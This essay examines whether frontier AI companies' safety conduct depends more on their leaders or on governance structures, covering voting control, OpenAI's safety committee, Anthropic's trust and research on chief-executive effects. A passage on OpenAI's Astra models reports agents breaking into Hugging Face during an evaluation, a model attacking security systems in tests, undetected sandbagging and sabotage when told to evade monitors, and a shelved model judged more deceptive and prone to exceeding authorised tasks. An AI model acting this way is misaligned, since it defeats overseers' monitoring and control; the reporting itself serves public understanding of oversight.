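# How Much Frontier AI Safety Depends on Individual Leaders and How Much on Institutional Structure

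## Who can decide what at a frontier AI company

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, the rocket maker that took over Elon Musk's AI firm xAI in February 2026. Each has made safety commitments, which are public promises to limit, test, delay or refuse something for the sake of safety. These promises are easy to make but may be hard to keep when a finished model looks dangerous and a competitor is about to sell a similar one.

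Observers disagree about what would hold a company to its word at that point. Some think it depends on the people in charge, while others think it depends on legal structure, meaning who can appoint, overrule and dismiss those people. More sceptical observers think competition and law constrain every company so tightly that neither the leader nor the structure matters much. To assess these views, it helps to know first who holds power in a company, on paper and in practice.

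### What a safety framework commits a company to

A company usually makes its fullest set of commitments in its safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. These capabilities include giving a novice real help with a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer networks. Staff test a new model for them before release. If the model crosses a threshold, the company has promised to add the matching safeguards, or to wait if it cannot. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

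At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether the model is safe enough to release, the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

Most of these rules are company policy, which the company can rewrite. It also sets the thresholds, arranges the tests and interprets the results. Outsiders are rarely party to the policy, so they have little standing to hold the company to an earlier version. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay on who could make Anthropic hold back, treats the company's scaling policy (its safety framework) as a self-imposed limit that Anthropic later loosened.

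A few commitments are more binding. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) the authority to require changes to safety procedures and to halt the release of a model that meets the company's own thresholds. OpenAI cannot drop this term just by editing a policy. State legislatures have also begun to act. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that may impose requirements on safety, governance, transparency and incident reporting.

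### From shareholders to staff

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive hires and directs everyone else. At Alphabet, Google's parent, a director needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting to be elected, under the company's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*. Directors face election every year and can be removed with or without cause, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

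Each party in this chain has direct authority only over the next. A shareholder who thinks a model too dangerous cannot order an engineer to withhold it and has to vote for different directors, who then have to instruct the chief executive or find a new one. Google and SpaceX have an extra level below the chief executive because their AI laboratories are parts of much larger businesses. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind under Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and shareholders do not vote on who holds Hassabis's post.

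Founders can hold more voting power than their economic stake would give them by using dual-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others. The gap between a controller's share of the votes and share of the economic ownership is called the wedge. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds 60.8% of the votes according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), almost entirely through shares with ten votes each. Those shares make up about 13.5% of Meta's stock, so the wedge is about 47 percentage points. Musk's wedge at SpaceX is nearly as wide. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) puts his economic share at about 42% and his votes at more than 80%.

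Anthropic reached a similar result in a different way. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of its November listing, provides for a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights. A company organised by the seven co-founders holds that share. The founders also own ordinary stock, about 240 million shares each according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), or roughly a tenth of the company in total.

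Adams and Ferreira find that roughly 35% of the companies that listed on American stock markets in 2025 gave some shares more votes than others, up from roughly 10% in 2000. Critics fear entrenchment, where a leader can stay in power regardless of performance or conduct. Defenders reply that a founder with an unusual plan needs room to carry it out. But as Adams and Ferreira point out, such founders can be wrong, and unequal voting rights protect them either way.

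One compromise is a sunset, a charter rule that ends special voting rights after a set time or event. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wants companies to move to one share, one vote within seven years of listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend the special rights. In a letter to SpaceX, CII (2026) objected that Musk's extra votes have no time limit and lapse only when the shares change hands. Anthropic's founder share can expire when founders leave, not on a set date.

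Anthropic and OpenAI are also both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of a PBC decide how to strike this balance, and few people can sue them over it.

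The more radical device is a mission guardian, a body such as a trust or nonprofit board that has power over a company to protect its purpose but lacks a normal investor's stake. According to a Fortune (2026) article on the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, only the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever installed a guardian that can override investors. OpenAI's guardian is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints and can remove the for-profit company's directors. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

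### Formal and real authority

The people who hold these rights may not be the ones who actually decide. In their 1997 paper "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations", the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

Suppose a board has the right to stop a release, but everything it knows about the model, from the test results to the likely cost of a delay, comes through the chief executive. The board can still refuse, but it has no independent ground for refusing and will usually approve what the chief executive recommends, so the chief executive effectively makes the decision.

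Aghion and Tirole put the point in a small model, which translates easily to this case. Let *E* be the probability that the board learns enough to judge for itself, and *e* the probability that the chief executive does. Let *B* be the value to the board of getting the outcome it prefers, and α the probability that the chief executive's favourite option would also give the board that outcome. Leaving aside the cost of gathering information, the board can expect:

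*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*

The first term covers cases in which the board knows enough to choose for itself, and the second covers cases in which it doesn't and approves what the chief executive proposes. In an invented example, the chief executive always knows the facts (*e* = 1). If the board informs itself 10% of the time, replacing a chief executive who shares its aims 90% of the time with one who shares them 50% of the time cuts the board's expected value from 0.91*B* to 0.55*B*. If the board informs itself 80% of the time, the same replacement cuts it only from 0.98*B* to 0.90*B*. How much a leader matters therefore depends on how much the people with formal authority can find out without that leader's help.

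The model fits a dangerous release imperfectly because it assumes that a board that blindly follows the chief executive risks nothing worse than a missed benefit, which makes following always sensible. A bad release could do far more harm than a delay, so an uninformed board has a reason to say no. But a board that said no whenever it was uninformed would block nearly everything, and shareholders or staff probably would not tolerate that for long.

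Some designers have tried to give overseers information as well as rights. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the LTBT's original terms entitle the trustees to advance notice of certain key actions by the board. OpenAI's history suggests why such information matters. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He was back four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Real authority therefore comes from the support of people the company cannot do without, as well as from knowledge.

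### Five companies compared

The table shows only formal authority. The figures for Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta come from their 2026 filings, and those for OpenAI come from Stokel-Walker. SpaceX's voting percentage comes from Fortune (2026), which took it from an amended filing in June. Where no special rule applies, the entries assume the usual company law rule that the board appoints the chief executive and can overrule management.

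| Company | Who holds most votes | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director; it owns 26% of the equity | The board, all of whose members the Foundation can replace | The chief executive or a designated alternative; the Foundation's SSC can also order a halt |
| Anthropic | The seven co-founders' joint share has 50.1% of general votes, but the LTBT elects four of seven directors | The board, whose majority the LTBT elects and can remove | Management, subject to the board; the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say |
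| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Co-founders Larry Page (27.4%) and Sergey Brin (25.3%) | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they vote together | Management, subject to the board; no mission guardian |
| Meta | Zuckerberg (60.8%) | The board, though Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on it | Zuckerberg as chief executive, subject to that same board; no mission guardian |
| SpaceX (AI division) | Musk (about 82.4%) | Only a majority of the ten-vote Class B shares, which Musk controls | Musk as chief executive; the board oversees risks that management handles; no mission guardian |

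The five companies differ most in how secure the chief executive's job is. Musk's position is the strongest because, under the charter, only Class B shareholders can remove him from the board and his leadership posts. They also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five of the eight. The table shows no such explicit protection for Zuckerberg, but he has enough votes to replace directors who oppose him. Alphabet looks more like an ordinary company than its share structure suggests. Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone, and neither is chief executive, so Pichai can lose his job without either founder losing control.

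Anthropic is the hardest company to classify. The LTBT elects most directors, and seven people jointly hold the founders' share. If most of them cannot agree, Lichtenberg explains, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. This gives each founder less personal control than Musk or Zuckerberg has. Yet the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company through that share for as long as enough of them stay, and that together with employees they can overrule the trust. These descriptions can both be true, because the trust's right to elect directors gives it less power if others can take that right away.

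The evidence for the last column is weaker than for the others because companies report voting power to a decimal place but are much vaguer about who can hold back a model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate at Anthropic for deferring to the board on that decision. OpenAI's arrangement is the clearest of the five, because a named committee outside management has a written right to halt a release. Even there, Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, warned that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

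The power to fire someone is also different from the power to stop a project. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that a board can dismiss a chief executive and a researcher can resign in protest, but neither act is a decision to delay the next training run. A right to halt a release is similarly limited, since the company may still train the model and use it internally.

### The question in a form that evidence can answer

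One way to compare the influence of leaders and structure is to ask how much a company's safety conduct would change if it had a new leader but the same structure, and how much if it had the same leader but a new structure. "Safety conduct" here has to mean things that outsiders can at least partly observe: whether the company delays or withholds models when its framework calls for it, how much it spends on testing, whether it weakens the framework under pressure, and which customers it refuses. A large change with a new leader and a small one with a new structure would favour the view that safety depends on who leads, while the opposite would favour structure. If conduct barely changed in either case, the explanation would have to lie outside the company, in competition and law.

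The effects of leaders and institutional structure cannot be cleanly separated, because there are only a handful of frontier AI companies and their leaders helped design their companies' structures. Anthropic's founders, for example, helped choose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. When a company with a careful founder and a strong charter acts carefully, either could be the reason. Research on chief executives and founder-controlled firms in other industries covers more cases, but those firms are less comparable to frontier AI companies.

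Events that separate a company's leader, structure and promises from one another are the most informative, and three kinds matter most here. A change of leadership removes the leader but leaves the rules in place. Investor pressure gives everyone involved in decisions, including directors, a financial reason to interpret the rules loosely. Government coercion may override both leader and structure, because a state can threaten a company's contracts or its freedom to operate regardless of its charter.

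## The view that safety rests on who leads

Anthropic's listing prospectus makes the case for trusting leaders. It describes the company's seven co-founders, who jointly hold a majority of general votes, as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on the filing. Lichtenberg quotes a warning in the prospectus that holders of the ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, so anyone who buys those shares is relying on the founders' judgement.

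People who think safety depends on leaders argue that the rules leave so much to whoever is in charge that new leaders would change a company's conduct more than new rules would. They can hold this view without believing that the present leaders are good.

### Discretion, appointments and loyalty

A safety framework may require a company to withhold a model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. Someone still has to decide how much help counts as real, and whether a safeguard that blocks most attempts is good enough. At OpenAI that person is Altman or his delegate. Given the same policy and test results, one chief executive might release the model and another might wait, without either breaking a rule.

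A public benefit purpose leaves a company's leaders even more discretion. Experts cited in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

Oversight bodies are supposed to limit this discretion, but leaders often help choose their members, as Anthropic's founders did with the LTBT's first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that entrusting such consequential decisions to five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". His remark challenges the view that the trust is an alternative to relying on character, since the trust moves that reliance from the founders to the trustees.

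The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in late October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees would have to rely on someone else to interpret a disputed safety test, and who that person was would matter a great deal.

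The board has a similar problem. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee, which normally proposes new directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the board supervises.

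Staff loyalty also gives leaders power, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Altman. A chief executive could also use that loyalty to strengthen a board, for instance by telling staff in advance to accept any decision to dismiss him. Anthropic has partly made staff support a formal power. Its employees other than the co-founders will receive a class of stock that carries votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights.

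### What the leaders themselves have said

The heads of the other laboratories have been less willing to argue that control should rest with them. In an interview with Bloomberg in June 2023, five months before OpenAI's board fired him, Altman said he had no special voting shares and did not want them. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," he said.

Musk wrote in January 2024 that he was uncomfortable building Tesla into a leader in AI without about 25% of its votes: "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned." At SpaceX, by contrast, nobody else can remove him. Hassabis has argued for an international research project, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, to take the last steps towards human-level AI. That would move some of the most important decisions out of any one company.

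All three men have publicly favoured some check on the leader, whatever their companies' charters now provide. These statements are weak evidence of what any of them would do under pressure, because praising a check is easy before anyone uses it.

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company, which makes it less likely that they would cut corners for personal gain. But the pledges don't guarantee good judgement. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" whose members sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. A founder who believes this might release a dangerous model with a clear conscience. The founders would also keep their say over the controlling vote after giving the money away.

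This view assumes that changing a company's leader changes what the company does. That is far from obvious, because boards tend to pick candidates with similar backgrounds, and a new chief executive inherits the previous one's products, staff and competitors. Economists and management scholars have spent decades trying to measure how much difference one leader makes.

### Dividing the variation

They usually use variance decomposition, which divides the differences in an outcome among its possible sources. In an invented example, two companies each have two successive chief executives, who serve two years each. The figures are the percentage of the research budget spent on safety testing.

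| Company and chief executive | First year | Second year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, first chief executive | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Company A, second chief executive | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Company B, first chief executive | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Company B, second chief executive | 13 | 15 | 14 |

The overall average is 9. Company A averages 6 and Company B averages 12, so each is 3 points away. Each chief executive is 2 points from their company's average, and each year is 1 point from its chief executive's average. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the squares of these three distances (9, 4 and 1) add to the total variance of 14. The company therefore accounts for 9/14 of the variation, or 64%, the chief executive for 29%, and year-to-year fluctuation for 7%.

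The 29% is a share of the differences and doesn't show what caused them. Company A's board may have wanted more testing and hired its second chief executive to provide it, in which case the table would look the same.

Chance can also make chief executives appear to matter when they don't. Suppose they had no effect and each company's spending varied at random from year to year. Average spending under chief executives who served two years each would still differ, because high and low years rarely cancel out over so short a time. If a company had two such chief executives, the method would on average attribute a third of the variation in its spending to them. If they served ten years each, it would still attribute about a twentieth to them.

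Markus Fitza made this objection in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 2014. According to *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* (Quigley, Crossland and Campbell, 2016), he concluded that most of the chief executive effect in earlier studies was due to chance. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in the same journal in 2017 that Fitza's method overstated the role of luck. They used a multilevel model, which gives less weight to differences based on only a few years of data, and still found an effect well above chance. Fitza then defended his original conclusion.

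The reply seems right that a better model can partly separate skill from luck with thousands of observations, but no model can do much with five companies. The most useful studies here instead follow managers from one company to another, or look at companies that lost a chief executive for reasons unrelated to performance.

### Managers who change companies

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tracked just over 500 top managers who had each worked at two or more large American companies, for at least three years at each. Their sample covered about 600 companies between 1969 and 1999. If two companies both made unusually many acquisitions, by their own standards, while the same manager was there, the manager probably had something to do with it.

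The statistical model treats an outcome such as research spending as the sum of a company effect, a year effect, measurable conditions such as cash flow, a manager effect and an unexplained remainder. Bertrand and Schoar first ran it without the manager effects and then added them. On average, the share of variation that the model explained, adjusted for the number of variables in it, rose by more than four percentage points. The gains varied widely between decisions:

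| Decision or result | Without managers | Adding chief executives | Adding all top managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| Research and development | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Debt | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| Dividends relative to earnings | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Overheads relative to sales | 46% | 83% | 83% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 74% | 77% |

The jump for overheads is much larger than the others and comes from a smaller sample, so it is probably unwise to rely on it. The result for research spending is more informative. Chief executives add little explanatory power there, and the company's own habits and circumstances explain most of the variation. For acquisitions, much of the gain comes from executives below the chief executive, especially division heads and chief operating officers. By analogy, a study of leadership at Google would need to look at Hassabis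 as well as Pichai.

Bertrand and Schoar say that they do not estimate a causal effect, since companies do not hire managers at random. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) also reports that Fee, Hadlock and Pierce could not reproduce their result in a larger sample in 2013.

### Illness and sudden death

Studying what happens when a chief executive is in hospital avoids much of the hiring problem, because the company keeps the same chief executive and only loses that person's attention for a while. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) took this approach, using records from 1996 to 2012 for 12,753 Danish companies, most of them small or medium-sized.

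Profitability and investment fell when chief executives were in hospital. The effects were larger in growing companies, family-controlled companies and industries that depend on skilled people. These traits seem more typical of AI laboratories than of heavy industry. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. This seems to conflict with Bertrand and Schoar's finding about division heads, though small Danish companies may not have divisions.

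The hospital study shows that a chief executive's work is valuable. It provides less evidence about whether a different chief executive would have made different choices, which is what matters for safety. Sudden deaths provide better evidence on that question, because they replace one leader with another at a moment nobody chose.

Quigley and colleagues studied 240 unexpected deaths of American chief executives between 1950 and 2009 and measured how far each company's share price moved from what the wider market would predict. Over the four trading days starting on the day of death, the average move in either direction was 3.0% in 1950–1969, 5.2% in 1970–1989 and 7.9% in 1990–2009, apparently because investors came to believe that individual chief executives mattered more. The price rose in 100 of the 240 cases, and gains and losses nearly cancelled out, with an average change of −0.3%.

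Share prices move over any four days, so these figures overstate the effect of the deaths. When a board chair who was not chief executive died, the average movement in the last period was 4.3%. Jenter and colleagues corrected for ordinary movement in a study of 152 sudden deaths between 1980 and 2012, and found an extra 3.6 percentage points of movement around the announcement. In a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%.

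They also checked whether investors were right. In the third of companies with the worst share-price reactions, failure over the next three years was 8.5 percentage points more common than in comparable companies, and in the third with the best reactions it was 5.7 points less common. Average performance barely changed after a death because some companies did much better and others much worse. This would explain why Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, who looked at averages after 109 deaths, found nothing unusual.

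The death studies are the best evidence that leaders matter, but share prices rose after many of the deaths, which implies that boards had left the wrong person in charge. Prices tended to fall when a young chief executive died and rise when an old one did, and the swings were wider for founders. But all the characteristics of leaders and companies together explained only a small part of the reactions, so it was hard to tell from the outside who the wrong leaders were.

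### The evidence closest to safety

Profit is a poor proxy for caution, and corporate social responsibility is a better one because it covers things like environmental protection and the treatment of workers, which a company can often neglect without an immediate penalty. In *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) studied social responsibility using a form of variance decomposition called "CEO in context", which tries to account for the circumstances a chief executive inherits before attributing anything to that person. Across more than 1,000 American companies, chief executives accounted for about 30% of the variation in social responsibility, according to a summary by Wealth and Society (2025).

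This large share fits the idea that leaders have the most influence where rules and markets constrain them least, but other sources still account for about 70%. Ratings of social responsibility are also an imperfect measure because they depend partly on what companies publish about themselves. A chief executive who likes publishing policies may score well without behaving much better, and an AI company with a long safety framework could be overrated in the same way.

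Theory gives reasons to expect leaders to matter more at an AI company than at most others. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos model managers who must choose where to direct their limited attention. In a complex environment, these managers concentrate on what they already understand, so small differences in expertise can produce very different companies. A chief executive who can follow a dispute about whether an AI model is deceiving its testers will probably ask about it, while one who came up through sales may focus on customers instead.

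Leaders may also keep their attitudes to risk when they change companies. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) followed managers between companies and found that individual managers help explain how exposed a company is to economy-wide shocks. Such exposure is very different from the risk of a catastrophe, but the finding suggests that some leaders accept dangers others would avoid.

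### Rare decisions with hidden results

These studies are hard to apply to safety decisions because a frontier AI company publishes accounts every quarter but may face only a few decisions a year in which its framework could plausibly block a release. If each chief executive in the invented example had served for one year instead of two, the method would attribute all the variation inside their companies to them, even if they had no influence. Judging an AI leader by one or two famous decisions makes the same error.

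The results of those decisions are also hard to see. A chief executive who releases a risky model that happens to cause no harm looks just like one who correctly judged a model to be safe. Careless leaders may even look better for a while, because their products come out sooner. Investors could predict which companies would suffer after a death because they had years of evidence about profits, but a board choosing a chief executive for caution has no comparable evidence. Share prices would not help the board either, because the shares might well rise if a chief executive who kept turning down lucrative but dangerous work died suddenly.

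Based on this research, a new leader could probably change an AI company's safety conduct considerably, especially on decisions that the company's rules leave open. The research gives no reliable figure for the size of that change, and the 30% for social responsibility should not be used as one.

It also leaves open why leaders matter, which affects what to do about their influence. Bertrand and Schoar offer two explanations. In the first, managers impose their own style on a company because oversight is weak, so strengthening it would reduce their influence. In the second, boards choose managers whose style suits the company's needs at the time. If the second is right, a chief executive's caution partly reflects the board's, and whoever appoints the directors has more influence over safety than the chief executive's record suggests. Bertrand and Schoar found that managers associated with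 better performance were more likely to work at better-governed companies, which fits the second explanation but could also mean that good managers prefer such companies.

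## The view that safety rests on binding structures

People who favor binding structures argue that if a chief executive's caution partly reflects the board's, a company that wants to stay cautious should worry less about who holds the top job than about who can appoint, overrule and dismiss that person. They can hold this view without thinking badly of the present leaders. In their view, a leader who sincerely makes a promise today cannot guarantee keeping it under pressure, and cannot bind a successor to it at all, without giving someone else the power to enforce it.

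### Why a sincere promise may not hold

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan can be the best available when someone makes it but no longer the best when it is time to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977, and their best-known example is a government that promises low inflation. Once workers have agreed to wages based on the promise, a burst of inflation would temporarily lower unemployment, so the government is tempted to break its word. Workers who foresee this don't believe the promise. Many countries later gave control of interest rates to central banks that ministers cannot easily overrule.

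An AI company could face the same temptation. Suppose a chief executive promises in January to hold back any model that crosses a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. The promise requires no sacrifice that month, and it helps with recruits, regulators and nervous customers. In September a model crosses the threshold while a competitor is days away from launching something similar. The chief executive may still be sincere, but holding back would now let the competitor launch first, the evidence of danger can be disputed, and someone will argue that a careful company must not fall behind a careless one. A successor who never made the promise would find it even easier to drop.

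Google's 2004 listing prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", according to the Associated Press. This well-known promise to investors had no legal force, so nobody outside the company could enforce it, and critics have since accused Google of abandoning it.

In a hypothetical example, a chief executive keeps the promise in 90% of hard cases, so the chance of keeping it in ten such cases in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An enforcer who stops half of the breaches raises that chance to about 60%, and one who stops nine in ten raises it to about 90%. Keeping the promise every time matters more than the average rate, because a single bad release might cause a catastrophe.

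The share of breaches that the enforcer stops is itself a product:

*f* × *a*

Here *f* is the chance that the enforcer finds out in time, and *a* is the chance that it then acts. An enforcer who always acts but hears about only one breach in ten will stop only one in ten. The example also overstates how effective enforcers are, because it assumes their failures are unrelated to the chief executive's. Money that tempts a chief executive would also tempt an enforcer who owned shares. For this reason, Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company.

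A public benefit charter does less than this. It mainly frees directors from a duty to shareholders that might otherwise push them toward the wrong decision. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter in 2022. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders, because it was so much higher than what their advisers thought the company was worth.

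But the public benefit form allows directors to put the public first without requiring them to. Anthropic conceded this when it introduced the LTBT in 2023, explaining that directors can weigh the public's interests but aren't answerable to the public, since only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) therefore argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". OpenAI and Anthropic have both built some, but in different places.

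### How a release moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Team tests new models for dangerous capabilities and reports to the internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG). *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) described how the company handled warnings at the time. The team could fast-track an urgent finding to the SAG's chair, and the SAG chose which cases to send to the company's leaders and the board. The leaders then made the decision, which the board could veto.

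The chief executive or a delegate still makes the release decision, but the SSC, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, is now the last check. It can demand more safeguards or order a halt, but a release does not need its approval.

The SSC's powers are harder to remove than most because of how OpenAI came to accept them. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation to raise money more easily. The arm belonged to a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so those of California and Delaware could have sued to block the change. They reviewed it for a year. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and he did not oppose the plan.

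The SSC can halt even a model that meets OpenAI's own thresholds, so its power goes beyond checking that staff have followed the rules. Companies set thresholds before they have seen the model, and a new model may be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to measure. The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to balance the two.

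Bonta's signature makes someone outside OpenAI a party to the promise, which was never true of Google's motto. But it would be a mistake to rely on that too heavily, because an attorney general is a politician with a large state to look after, and a successor might have little interest in AI. The office would also need to learn of a breach, and the people best placed to report one work for OpenAI.

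### The people on both sides of the table

When OpenAI restructured, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. The Foundation had the right to replace the company's directors, but the people deciding whether to use it would mostly have been deciding whether to replace themselves.

One advantage of this overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings know its plans, its finances and the state of its models. A wholly separate board could approve decisions based only on what the chief executive chose to tell it. But these directors also spend most of their time on the company's business, and it is hard for them to judge with an open mind whether to block a sales plan they have just approved.

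The memorandum addresses this problem through one person, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the SSC and sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and see the safety information its directors receive, without taking on their duties to shareholders.

The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano on similar terms, as a member of its board and the SSC and a non-voting observer on the company's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. His background equips him well to notice gaps in a safety case. He was also one of the LTBT's first five trustees, so he has now served on oversight bodies for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

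Christiano's appointment gives OpenAI's committee an expert tester, but the government loses much of his help with testing. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government body that tests frontier models. In that job he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models.

Two specialists may also be too few to win a vote. In late 2025 the SSC had four members, and all but Kolter were also directors of the company. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had added safeguards. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. A committee can restrain a company without ever objecting, since staff may avoid proposing what they expect it to refuse.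 But outsiders can't tell whether a committee has that effect or would simply never object.

### Two decisions on Astra

OpenAI had to apply its procedure to its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

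OpenAI had already slowed down after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. It judged the safeguards sufficient in the September announcement and released the model two days later.

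The published evidence was encouraging but mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated evaluation, OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for catching misconduct. When testers told the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

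Whether this was good enough for release was a matter of judgement. A refusal rate of 91.5% lets through about one in twelve of the test requests, though further layers of protection might catch some of those. Neither post gives a threshold for release, so it matters a good deal who made the decision.

OpenAI did not name that person or body in either post, and attributed the judgement only to "we". Under the company's procedure, the decision belonged to Altman or a delegate, and the SSC could intervene. Neither post mentions the SSC, so it is unclear from them whether the committee asked for some of the delay, examined the model and agreed, or simply let the decision stand.

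By contrast, Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Jain's explanation doesn't establish whether the safety staff, Altman or the SSC made the decision.

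Shelving a flagship model is expensive, which makes it better evidence of restraint than any published policy. But it supports the case for binding structures only if a structure caused it. That would be true if the SSC ordered the halt, or if Altman held the model back because he expected the SSC to do so. If he would have done the same without the committee, the credit belongs to him. The Hugging Face break-in adds a third possible cause, because after an incident like that, fear of lawsuits and regulators might have stopped the release even at a company with neither a cautious leader nor a strong committee. OpenAI could clear up much of this by saying who decides on each model at the Critical level and whether the SSC reviewed the decision.

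### What Anthropic's trust can and cannot do

Anthropic gave the enforcement role to a body further from the release decision, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). In 2023 it reasoned that customers, workers and suppliers can refuse to deal with a company on bad terms, while the general public has no contract to negotiate. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects, good and bad, on people without such contracts. The LTBT was its attempt to create a new kind of stockholder that would act in the public's interest.

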